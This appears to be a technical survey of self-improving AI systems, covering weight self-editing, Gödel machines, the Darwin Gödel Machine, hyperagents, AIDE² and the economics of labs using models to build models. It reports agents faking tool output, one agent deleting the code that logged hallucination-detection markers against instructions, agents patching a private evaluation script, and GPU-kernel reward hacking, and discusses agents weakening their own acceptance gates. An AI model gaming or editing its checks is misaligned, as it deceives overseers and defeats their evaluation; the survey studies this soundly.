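On GSM8K, a small model came within five points of the score from the edit that took Astra about 20 hours, but random search did as well as self-editing in the shuffled version. On MATH-500, random search did worse than self-editing. It found no improvement with the same number of trials and reached only 13.6% with about 70% more. The model's proposals therefore helped on the harder test, but its understanding of its own weights can't explain much of the gain.

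The proposals themselves look more like luck. To get from 11.8% to 61.0%, the model opened the first layer on the list and took its first two tensors. It read that the mean of the second was −1.979, then multiplied the first tensor by that number and added it to the second. It explained that it was undoing somebody's mistaken multiplication of these weights by this number, although undoing a multiplication requires dividing. Correct answers on the two practice batches still rose from 12 and 20 to 78 and 87. The model's full explanation for another edit was "The cost of one chair is $11", a sentence copied from an answer to a practice question.

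With the ordered list, 62% of valid edits went to the first layer, compared with 2.9% with the shuffled list. All 15 of the best models from the ordered version had changed the same first-layer tensor, which sets how fast that layer's memory fades. One of them had changed only the 16 numbers in that tensor. Fan and colleagues' best edit also made memory fade faster, so the rate of fading may be a real weak point in this family of models. But the small model seems to have found it by starting at the top of the list. A fair comparison for the 61.0% would be a random search that also concentrates on the first few tensors.

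The highest scores also come from the best of many runs. Ling and colleagues chose six runs per test before seeing any results, and in the ordered version these gained an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500. An ordinary run was therefore still useful, but far less so than the best. In the shuffled version, more than 40% of the rounds that kept an edit lowered accuracy on separate validation questions, because an edit can do well on a small batch of practice questions by luck.

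In another comparison, the original model proposed all the edits, and only the model answering the questions changed. These runs did about as well on average as those in which the editor also changed, so letting the editor change itself brought no clear benefit in this experiment.

Random edits probably work because a loop is easy to disturb. Ling and colleagues tried 352 random edits one at a time on GSM8K, of which 24 raised accuracy by more than chance would explain and 78 lowered it. Trial and selection can therefore find a useful edit without understanding the weights. This becomes harder when improvement requires many weights to change together in the right way. The random program could not produce Astra's main edit, which used a direction computed from the model's activations and remained far ahead on MATH-500.

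### Why one study needed 27 billion weights and another 800 million

Fan and colleagues found that models with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights couldn't improve themselves, yet Ling and colleagues found large gains in a model smaller than any of them. The smaller models in Fan and colleagues' study had plenty of room to improve. At the start, the 2-billion-weight model ran out of tokens in 86.7% of its answers, compared with 35.2% for the largest model.

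The most likely reason is that the model had different tasks in the two experiments. Fan and colleagues' models had to write working code, decide what to measure, design their own tests and act on the results. The 2-billion-weight model failed at writing the code, and the 4- and 9-billion-weight models failed to act on evidence that their edits were harmful. In Self-WSP, the form rules out badly formatted edits and the fixed program rejects harmful ones, so the model only has to propose edits, and many of them can be bad. Of its 11,580 proposals, 69% were invalid, and the program kept only 12% of the valid ones.

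Ling and colleagues' model also had many more chances to find a useful edit. In the ordered version, they ran 24 searches per test from the original model and reported the best three, while each of the smaller models in the other study had one session on its own weights. Fan and colleagues come close to this explanation when they write that scale adds the experiment around the edit rather than the edit itself. A small model can still find a useful edit if people do the testing work that a large model can partly do for itself.

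Neither study shows how much the larger model's insight matters. Its best edit adds one number, 0.5, to the same setting in 48 layers, and a person could try ten such numbers in an afternoon. Giving a random program the larger model's weights, the same set of operations and the same number of tests would help show how much the insight adds. Putting the 2-billion-weight model into Self-WSP's loop would show whether it failed because it couldn't find a good edit or because it couldn't run the experiment.

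## Agents that rewrite their own code

A program can rewrite its own code more easily than a model can rewrite its weights, because code is short and written to be read and edited. But the program still needs a rule for deciding which rewrites to keep. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed the strictest rule, under which a program may change itself only after proving that the change will be useful. Systems built since then use tests instead of proofs.

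### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which could be any learning program, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The machine can rewrite the code of both. Its designers also give it axioms that describe how the hardware works, what the environment might do, what the initial code is, and what counts as success. Success is usually the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life, after accounting for the resources its own computation uses.

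The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it now has higher expected utility than continuing to search. When the searcher finds both, the machine runs the new program, which can overwrite anything, including the searcher. The proof needs no separate check, because every line the searcher adds must be an axiom, a fact read from the machine's memory, or a consequence of earlier lines.

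The searcher looks for proofs by running small programs that generate them. Each program has a probability p, which is lower for longer programs. In phase i, every program with p of at least 1/2ⁱ runs for 2ⁱ × p steps. A program with p = 1/8 gets one step in phase 3, two in phase 4 and 128 in phase 10. Any program that can produce a useful proof will eventually get enough time, and the whole search takes roughly 1/p times as long as running that program alone. This factor doesn't depend on how hard the proof is, so Schmidhuber can show that the search has the best possible order of complexity. But the factor can be enormous. In a language with 50 instructions, a program of 20 instructions has p = 1/50²⁰, so the factor is about 10³⁴.

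The main theorem about the machine is that every rewrite it accepts is "globally optimal". Suppose the machine has 100 days left and earns 10 points a day, and further searching would lead it to a version that earns 20 points a day from the second day onwards. Continuing to search is worth 10 + 99 × 20 = 1,990 points. Now suppose it considers a rewrite that earns 12 points a day. If the rewrite deletes the proof searcher, it's worth only 1,200 points, so the machine can't prove that switching is better. If the rewrite keeps the searcher, and the better version still arrives on the second day, it's worth 12 + 1,980 = 1,992 points, and the machine can switch. The value of waiting includes every rewrite the machine might find later, so the machine won't accept a small gain that prevents a larger one.

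The same comparison applies when the machine improves the code that it uses to improve itself. The learned update rules described earlier each had an outer procedure that they couldn't change. Here, a proof that a rewrite is useful covers the rewrite's effect on all later rewrites, so the machine doesn't need another level above it. The machine can change its own goal, but only if the change is better according to the old goal.

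The optimality theorem holds only relative to the axioms and the initial search method. If the axioms describe the world wrongly, the machine could prove that a harmful change is useful. If they are too weak to prove that a change is useful, the machine won't make it, even if it would help. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent system that includes arithmetic has true statements it can't prove, so some useful rewrites may be out of reach even with unlimited computing power.

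The much bigger problem is proving in practice that a change will help. Schmidhuber's examples of easy proofs include doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher, and abandoning a long set-up phase in a world where pressing a lever brings reward. The benefit follows almost directly from the axioms. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that the situation is very different for an agent built around a language model. A tool for running tests might help such an agent or confuse it, depending on the model's training and the task. To prove that the tool helps, one would have to work out from billions of weights how the model would use it, on tasks that nobody has described in axioms. It is far easier to give the agent the tool and count how many tasks it solves.

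Schmidhuber's earlier "success-story algorithm" had also used this kind of evidence. It let a learner modify itself and later undid any modifications that had not been followed by a higher rate of reward.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues' system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, rewrites coding agents. A coding agent is a language model with a scaffold that lets it read, write and run code. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Its model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each iteration of the search went as follows:

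1. The software picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks and proposes one new feature. It then writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more. On the main benchmark, the most promising agents then get another 140.
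4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Suppose an agent's weight in the draw for the next parent is its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.1. An agent that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.3, so it is three times as likely to be chosen.

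The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks in existing Python projects. After 80 iterations and about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks it was given, up from 20.0% for the first agent. It could view files by line and replace specific strings, while the first agent could only view or replace whole files. It also made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose the best one.

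A second search used Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The smaller gain on the full benchmark is a reason to be cautious about the SWE-bench figure too, since the best of about 80 agents may owe part of its score to luck.

Two comparison runs each removed one part of the system. In the first, the original agent, rather than the improved ones, wrote all the modifications. Scores rose early on, but the gains soon tapered off, which suggests that the improved agents were better at writing further improvements. The weight-editing experiments lacked this comparison between a revised and an unrevised updater. The second run had no archive, so each agent was built from the latest working version. One bad modification then made later progress harder.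 The full system could recover from bad modifications, and the ancestry of its best SWE-bench agent includes two agents that scored worse than their parents.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the final agents in conditions they had not evolved for. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Change from the original search | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench agent, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the model | 23.0 | 33.0 |
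| SWE-bench agent, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench agent, tested on Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Polyglot agent, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 |

The evolved scaffold helped a newer Claude model even more than the one it had evolved with, so it can't have been just a collection of tricks specific to the original model. Transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench was much weaker, perhaps because most Polyglot tasks involve writing a solution in a single file.

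In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and said that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, and among 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Since the first and last agents used the same model, these faults probably don't explain the whole rise from 20% to 50%, but they make the 50% score hard to interpret. The Polyglot results are useful because that benchmark is less likely to have been in the training data.

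Making several attempts and picking the best also uses more computing per task, so some of the improvement may come from computing that people could have added without any self-modification. *Dalek* (2026) cites a comparison by Wang et al. in which automatically evolved scaffolds did not consistently beat simply giving a model more computing per task, when both had the same budget and feedback. The scaffolds also generalised poorly to held-out tasks.

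In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to use the system to reduce hallucination. Their agents sometimes wrote fake tool output instead of running the tool, and a checking function looked for special markers to detect this. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that logged the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The score no longer measured whether the agent was making things up. The agent could do this because the check depended on code it was allowed to edit.

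The language model's weights stayed frozen throughout. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) compares such a system to a craftsman who can do more by improving his workshop but cannot improve his hands. It argues that self-revision eventually stops producing improvements if an agent always has the same possible changes to choose from. For improvement to keep accelerating, the agent must keep gaining new options. A system with a frozen model has not necessarily reached its limit, because new tools can make further changes possible.

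The model also has to be good enough to start with. STOP, a system from 2024, took a program that improves other programs and had it improve its own code. According to *Dalek*, average performance rose over the iterations with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that a high-scoring agent is a good starting point for further changes. But an agent might score well through a tangle of special cases that makes its code hard to improve, while a lower-scoring agent with cleaner code might lead to much better successors.

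The Huxley-Gödel Machine, developed at KAUST in Saudi Arabia, rates an agent by the performance of its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) calls this measure clade-level metaproductivity. Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks, and its two children solve 18 and 15. Agent B solves only 24, but its children solve 30 and 27. In total, A's clade solves 63 out of 180, or 35%, and B's solves 81 out of 180, or 45%. B therefore ranks higher on the clade measure, even though A has the higher individual score.

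These estimates are unreliable when an agent has few descendants, so the system uses Thompson sampling. It draws a plausible success rate at random for each agent, based on the agent's results so far, and picks the agent with the highest draw. The draws vary more for agents with few results, so these agents still have a chance of being picked.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports that the search ran 2.38 to 6.86 times faster than the Darwin Gödel Machine. Under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this measure for every agent could simulate Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine, so *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the design as an approximation to that ideal. But the true value depends on descendants that don't exist yet, so the system has to estimate it from existing ones, whose scores still come from a benchmark that people chose.

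### Hyperagents: an editable improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents looked for improvements using a procedure that people had written for coding and that the agents couldn't change. They could still get better at self-modification because modifying an agent is a coding task. Getting better at writing poetry wouldn't necessarily make an agent better at rewriting its own code.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this procedure editable. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the whole program, including itself. The rest of the system is the same as before, with an archive, a fixed rule for choosing parents and a frozen language model.

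This brought no advantage on coding. The score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The advantage appeared on two other tasks, which the system worked on together in each run: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The search used rewards for walking, but in the final test the system had to write a reward that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives the median test scores of five runs.

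| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine that people adapted to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The hyperagents did about as well as the system that people had adapted by hand, and the differences between the two were not statistically significant. This is useful because no one had to adapt the hyperagents.

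The first agent scored zero in the paper column because its answers were in the wrong format, so much of the rise to 0.710 came from correcting the format. Records that one agent kept during the search imply that about half the papers it saw were accepted, so a program that always answered "accept" in the right format would have scored about 0.5.

Some of the most useful changes were to the meta agent. It began to record scores across generations and keep notes on what had worked. In one note, it wrote that generation 55 was the most accurate at judging papers but too harsh, and that generation 64 was more balanced, so the next version should combine the two. It later noted that a change had overcorrected and made the agent accept 94% of papers.

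Zhang and colleagues tested whether these changes had made the hyperagents better at improving by moving them to a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They froze each meta agent, the part that writes the changes, and gave it 50 iterations to produce a better task agent. The original meta agent achieved a median gain of 0.0, compared with 0.630 for the evolved hyperagents. Moving only the evolved meta agent and starting from the original task agent gave a gain of 0.620, while moving only the evolved task agent gave 0.100, so nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent.

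This is direct evidence that a system improved its own updater and that the improvement carried over to another subject. But the starting agents again scored zero on the new task, at least partly because of the answer format, so a meta agent that had learned to check formats would have a large advantage. The advantage also shrank when the original meta agent could rewrite itself too. After 200 iterations, runs that started from evolved hyperagents reached 0.640 and runs from scratch reached 0.610, which is not a significant difference. Earlier self-improvement made later improvement faster but didn't clearly lead to a better final result.

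Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement. People still chose the tasks, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for picking parents.

### AIDE²: rewrites that must win on hidden data

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses two weaknesses of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its system, AIDE², gives every agent the same budget per task, so an agent can't raise its score just by using a larger budget. It also uses results that an agent never sees to decide whether to accept it.

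The agents that AIDE² rewrites do research tasks in which they repeatedly edit a program to raise a score. The tasks include training models, solving combinatorial problems and improving the scaffolds of other agents. While an agent works, it sees a public score for each attempt. When its budget runs out, it submits one solution, which the software scores on private data. The agent's grade is its average private score over all the tasks. An outer-loop agent then rewrites the best agent so far, and the software keeps the rewrite only if its grade is higher.

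In an eight-day run, the software accepted seven of 99 rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. It accepted two and four rewrites in two further runs. About a quarter of the working rewrites it rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public scores, so choosing by those scores would have led to many bad choices. Private data doesn't remove all the luck, though. Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as noise, and the seven accepted rewrites raised the grade by only about 0.011 each on average.

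Performance on four benchmarks that were not used in the search is a better check. The researchers, who all work at Weco AI, compared the evolved agents with the company's production agent, which people had developed over two years.

| Benchmark | First agent | After 47 steps | After 85 steps | Production agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
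| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent beat the first one on all four. Its lead over the production agent is clear only in the programming contests and forecasting, and the forecasting result comes from three runs of one task. The production agent was also a weak baseline in the contests, where it scored slightly lower than the simple agent the search started from.

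A good scaffold can sometimes make up for a weaker model. With a larger budget on the contests, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the evolved scaffold, while Anthropic's much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the original one. However, Fable 5 did about equally well with either scaffold in the machine-learning competitions.

One likely reason for the gains is that the first agent wasted its budget by putting every earlier attempt into each new prompt, so its prompts kept growing. The evolved agent used short summaries instead, and on two of the benchmarks its prompts were typically about 50 times smaller by the end of a run. The evolved agent also had a better way of choosing what to try. The first agent always worked on its best solution so far, while the evolved agent switched between five broad strategies and every five steps tried a different strategy on its best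 solution.

One rule added in the new code was supposed to avoid solutions that had scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed it on the held-out runs, it never changed which solution was chosen.

Another change altered the evaluation. The private scoring script for one task had a bug that made every test case fail if any one did. The evolved agent included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. That is a fair description, but it also means that the agent's code could affect how the private test ran. The patch could raise the agent's grade on that task without improving its solutions, and a harmful patch might have been able to do the same.

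The researchers also looked for reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. The agents wrote GPU kernels, small programs for graphics processors, and saw how fast each one ran in isolation. The researchers then used the kernels to train real models, and counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel crashed or lost more than half of its speed-up. The rate fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the production agent. With only 38 cases, the gap between the final and production agents is about three kernels. The fall from 55% is more convincing, though it's unclear which rewrites caused it. One possible cause is that the evolved agent included a reminder in every coding prompt that hidden data would decide the final score.

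The phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the paper's title fits the main run only loosely. Each accepted rewrite became the starting code for the next, but the evolved agents did not rewrite themselves. The production agent wrote all the rewrites, using the stronger model Claude Opus 4.7.

Srikanth and colleagues tried the other arrangement in what they call an ignition test. They put the agent from step 47 in the outer loop and had it rewrite a copy of itself for 50 steps. In the comparison runs, the production agent rewrote the same starting agent. Across three runs each, the average grade was 0.780 with the evolved agent as editor and 0.782 with the production agent. Grades came near their final level in about 20 steps with the evolved agent and about 40 with the production agent, but the runs varied too much for the researchers to call this a real difference. They didn't try the first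 agent as an editor, so the test can't show whether the earlier rewrites had made the evolved agent better at rewriting.

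## Testing whether a change helps and whether gains build up

The ignition test did not show which agent was the better editor, because scores varied more between runs than between the two agents. A self-improving system has the same problem each time it decides whether to keep a change. It relies on a score that depends partly on chance, and any mistake becomes part of the system that makes the next change.

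### Five acceptance tests

| Test | Example | What counts in a change's favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Gödel machine | A proof that switching now beats waiting | Useful changes to a language model are too hard to prove |
| Visible benchmark | Darwin Gödel Machine | A high score | The system may exploit the test |
| Hidden problems | SELFWRITE, AIDE² | A higher score on problems the editor can't see | Picking the best of many attempts rewards luck |
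| The model's own opinion | Self-review of generated code | A high rating from the model | The model may share the blind spots of whatever it rates |
| Success-story rule | Schmidhuber's early learner | Faster reward since the change | Something else may have caused the rise |

A system's own judgement of a change is especially unreliable when the change can alter its goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) compares two kinds of idealised agent. One maximises whatever value its utility function gives at each moment, so it has an incentive to modify itself, for example by adopting a goal that any outcome satisfies. The other uses its current utility function to judge the future, including the effects of modifying itself, and the paper proves that it won't make such a change. The Gödel machine's rule about goals works the same way. But the proof assumes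 that the agent already knows what each modification would do, and an acceptance test has to find that out.

*On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (Schmidhuber, 1994) describes a learner that picks its instructions at random, with adjustable probabilities. Some instructions change those probabilities, so learning is itself something the program can do. The success-story rule determines which changes are kept. For each change still in force, the learner tracks its average reward per unit of time since that change. It keeps the change only while this average is higher than its average since the start and since every earlier surviving change. Otherwise it restores the old probabilities, which it has saved on a stack.

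Suppose the learner makes change A at step 1,000, when it has earned 100 points, and change B at step 2,000, when it has earned 250. By step 3,000 it has earned 390. Its average is 0.130 points per step since the start, 0.145 since A and 0.140 since B. The learner keeps A because 0.145 is more than 0.130. It undoes B because 0.140 is less than 0.145, even though 0.140 is more than the average since the start.

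Unlike most of the other tests, this rule counts time spent on learning and testing against a change. It also keeps evaluating each change indefinitely, with credit for later changes that it makes possible, whereas SELFWRITE merges an edit after a single test. The weakness is that the learner has nothing to compare itself with. If the environment happens to start giving more reward just after step 2,000, B gets the credit. Schmidhuber accepted this because he wanted a learner for a world that nobody can reset. Software developers can usually reset the environment, so they can run the old and new versions on the same problems. That is a much better comparison, but it can also mislead.

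### The best of eight useless edits

In each generation, SELFWRITE tests up to eight edits on its hidden gate and merges the best one if it shows any gain. Suppose it tests eight edits and none has any effect, so that every measured difference is error. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard error of one point, the best of the eight will look 1.4 points better than the unedited model on average. The chance that at least one looks better is 1 − (1/2)⁸, or 99.6%, so the software would almost certainly merge a useless edit.

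| Useless edits tested | Expected gain of the best, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 1.42 |
| 40 | 2.16 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

SELFWRITE's accepted gains were 1.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7 points. All are less than 1.4 points, which is how much better the best of eight useless edits would look with a standard error of one point. Zhang and Li don't report the standard errors of these gains, so the one-point figure is an assumption. It is plausible, since the intervals in Fan and colleagues' similar test imply an error of 0.7 to 0.9 points. With an error of half a point, the best useless edit would look only 0.7 points better, and the first gain would be harder to attribute to luck.

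The comparison with 1.4 applies only to the first generation. Every generation used the same gate problems and random seed, and the reported scores add up exactly, so any luck in a winning edit became part of the score that later edits had to beat. If five generations produced 40 useless edits with one-point errors, the expected gains would be 1.42, 0.34, 0.18, 0.12 and 0.09. They would total about 2.2 points, and about 22% of such runs would match or exceed SELFWRITE's 2.5. Luck alone can produce a large first gain followed by smaller ones, although the fourth gain of 0.7 fits this pattern less well.

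The edits may still help. They raised the score by 1.45 points on problems outside the loop, and this estimate isn't biased upward because nobody selected the edits for doing well on those problems. However, its margin of error is about as large as the gain.

Zhang and Li's software computed a 95% interval for every edit and showed it to later editing sessions, but the acceptance rule didn't use it and would have accepted an edit for one extra correct answer in 2,000. To limit the chance of merging a useless edit to 5% per generation, the rule would have to require a gain of about 2.5 points, and then SELFWRITE would have merged nothing. Alternatively, more testing would reduce the error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of answers if the number of problems grows too. Cutting the error from one point to 0.2 would take 25 times as many answers, or 50,000 per edit. Picking a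 winner on one set of problems and then testing only that winner on a fresh set takes less testing.

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as much testing. This is an obstacle to long runs of self-improvement, because gains usually shrink once the obvious faults are fixed. Schmidhuber's rule would count the extra testing time against the system, whereas most reports of self-improvement leave it out of the score.

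### When changes outrun the evidence

A change can also raise the score while making the system worse at learning. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, call this the utility-learning tension. Their example is a learner that sorts points on a line into two classes by whether a polynomial is positive or negative at each point. A polynomial of degree d can change sign up to d times, which is enough to fit any pattern of labels on d + 1 points. Suppose the learner has ten examples and raises the degree whenever this improves the fit. By degree 9 it can fit all ten perfectly, even if the labels are random and the fit doesn't help it classify an eleventh point.

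The VC dimension of a family of predictors, a standard measure of its capacity, is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible pattern. For the polynomials it is d + 1. Wang and colleagues consider the set of all predictors that an agent could reach through changes it would accept. They prove that the agent is guaranteed to learn if and only if the whole set has finite VC dimension. The guarantee is that, for any source of data, enough examples will bring the error close to the lowest that the set allows.

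Limiting the capacity of each version of the agent separately isn't enough, because an agent that can move freely among infinitely many families of predictors may be able to fit anything, even if each family has only one predictor and therefore a capacity of zero.

The paper's remedy, Two-Gate, accepts a change only if the new version beats the old one by a set margin on separate validation data and stays within a collection of predictors whose capacity is capped before that data is seen. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least some amount τ, which also limits how many changes the agent can accept. If the error starts at 26%, the best predictor in the collection has an error of 10%, and τ is one percentage point, the agent can accept at most 16 changes.

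Two-Gate also solves the selection problem, because the guarantee holds however many changes the agent tries on the same validation data. But it requires a very large margin of improvement, 2ε + τ, where ε is roughly √((K + ln(1/δ))/n) for a capacity K, a risk of failure δ and n validation examples. With K = 10, δ = 5% and n = 500, and ignoring a constant factor, ε is about 16 percentage points, so a change would have to gain more than 32 points to pass.

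SELFWRITE edits a network with 27 billion 16-bit weights. The network has a finite number of possible settings, so its capacity can't exceed 432 billion, however SELFWRITE edits it. SELFWRITE therefore satisfies the theorem's condition automatically, but a guarantee based on that limit would need far more than 432 billion examples. A coding agent that keeps adding tools and stored notes has no built-in limit on its capacity. Wang and colleagues discuss this kind of agent as a modern counterpart of the polynomial learner.

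An agent that loses the guarantee may still be able to learn, because the guarantee covers the worst possible source of data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large networks often do far better than worst-case theory predicts. To prove that an agent would grow without limit, they assume that it can always add capacity and that its utility function rewards capacity directly. The theory also assumes that the data come independently from one unchanging source, which isn't true of an agent that writes its own training problems.

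The Two-Gate guarantee also fails if the agent can weaken the gate. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed the markers for detecting fake tool output did something similar. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the gate fixed, enforcing it from outside or guarding it with another gate. The other gate would also need a guard, and they don't claim to have solved this. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the theory to correction by people. An agent that has enlarged itself without limit may no longer learn the general lesson from a finite number of corrections.

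### Adding up a series of gains

Even if every accepted change is a real improvement, the total may stay small. Suppose the first round gains g and each later round gains k times as much as the one before. The total is

T = g + kg + k²g + k³g + …

If k is less than 1, the total approaches a limit. Multiplying the series by k gives the same series without its first term, so T − kT = g, and T = g/(1 − k). If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. For a first gain of 1:

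| k | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 50 | None |
| 1.1 | 3.31 | 15.9 | 1,164 | None |

(The gains must be on a scale without a ceiling. A percentage of problems solved can't pass 100, whatever k is.)

After three rounds, a process that will stop at 10 looks much like one that will never stop. Most self-improvement experiments have only a few accepted rounds, with noise as large as the gains. In SELFWRITE, the ratio of each gain to the one before was 0.42, then 0.2, then 7, then 0, so we can't learn anything useful about k from it.

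k can also change over time. It rises if each change makes the system better at finding the next one, and falls as the system uses up the easy improvements. The hyperagents experiment showed signs of both, since the evolved agents had an early lead on a new task, but it had mostly disappeared after 200 iterations.

The length of a round also matters. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. With k = 1, the total would grow without limit as the end of the second year approached, while with k = 0.5 it would still level off at 2. Real rounds can't shrink to nothing, since training and testing take time. But shorter rounds can bring a limited amount of progress much sooner.

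### A whole laboratory as the improving system

AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones, so a company and its models together can count as a self-improving system. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* what would make such a system's progress accelerate without more staff or computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues focus on algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a new method reaches the same capability with half the training compute. Higher efficiency affects the pace of further improvement in two ways. It has a direct effect, because earlier discoveries can make later ones easier or harder to find, and an indirect one, because it produces more capable models that then help with the research. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%, then multiply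 the elasticities along each loop and add the results. If the direct effect is 0.2, efficiency affects capability with an elasticity of 0.8 and capability affects research with one of 0.5, the total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

If the total is 1, efficiency grows by the same percentage every year. If it is above 1, the percentage rises, which is what they mean by self-sustaining acceleration. If it is below 1, the percentage falls. They call this "fizzling out", but progress here has no upper limit, unlike in the series with k below 1. With a constant total of 0.5, efficiency eventually grows like the square of time, and the yearly percentage gains shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The sum of those fractions takes 12,367 terms to pass 10, but it eventually passes every number.

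To see where AI companies stand, the paper rearranges the condition into a product of three numbers that must exceed 1:

- The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year.
- The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5. The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and a model gains about 6.5 index points when its training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7).
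- The response of research effort to capability is unknown.

The unknown number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra index point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%.

To estimate the actual figure roughly, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume no productivity gain at the start of that period. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Fourfold growth over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives a product of about 0.56. For the product to reach 1, staff would have had to become about 12 times as productive. They conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger.

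That conclusion depends on estimates that could be off in either direction. The fourfold figure is a self-estimate that the paper considers very likely too high, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. But the paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing only that estimate lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the observed 9%. The 9% is also an average over the whole period, so the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did.

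### How much of the research Claude leads

More direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used internal work records, including Slack messages, to rate its AI research and development from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human in the loop). At level 4, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at this level rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% was at or above level 3, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic found no area of the work at level 5.

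These figures show who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the 26% took no time and the rest went at its old pace, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Claude's help with the remaining work could raise that figure, and the time people spend supervising could lower it.

This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the part of a process that nobody has sped up limits the speed of the whole. If writing code and reviewing it take 50 hours each, making the writing ten times faster cuts the total from 100 hours to 55. Making it a hundred times faster cuts the total only to 50.5. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review at Anthropic is now holding up the code that Claude writes.

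Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to make progress come in spurts. A program that uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed, no matter how capable the model that rewrites it. AI should help most with improvements that are quick to check, such as faster code, and less with new network designs, which take expensive experiments to test. The loop could therefore speed up research on algorithms, and perhaps mathematics and programming too, without speeding up the rest of the economy to a similar degree.

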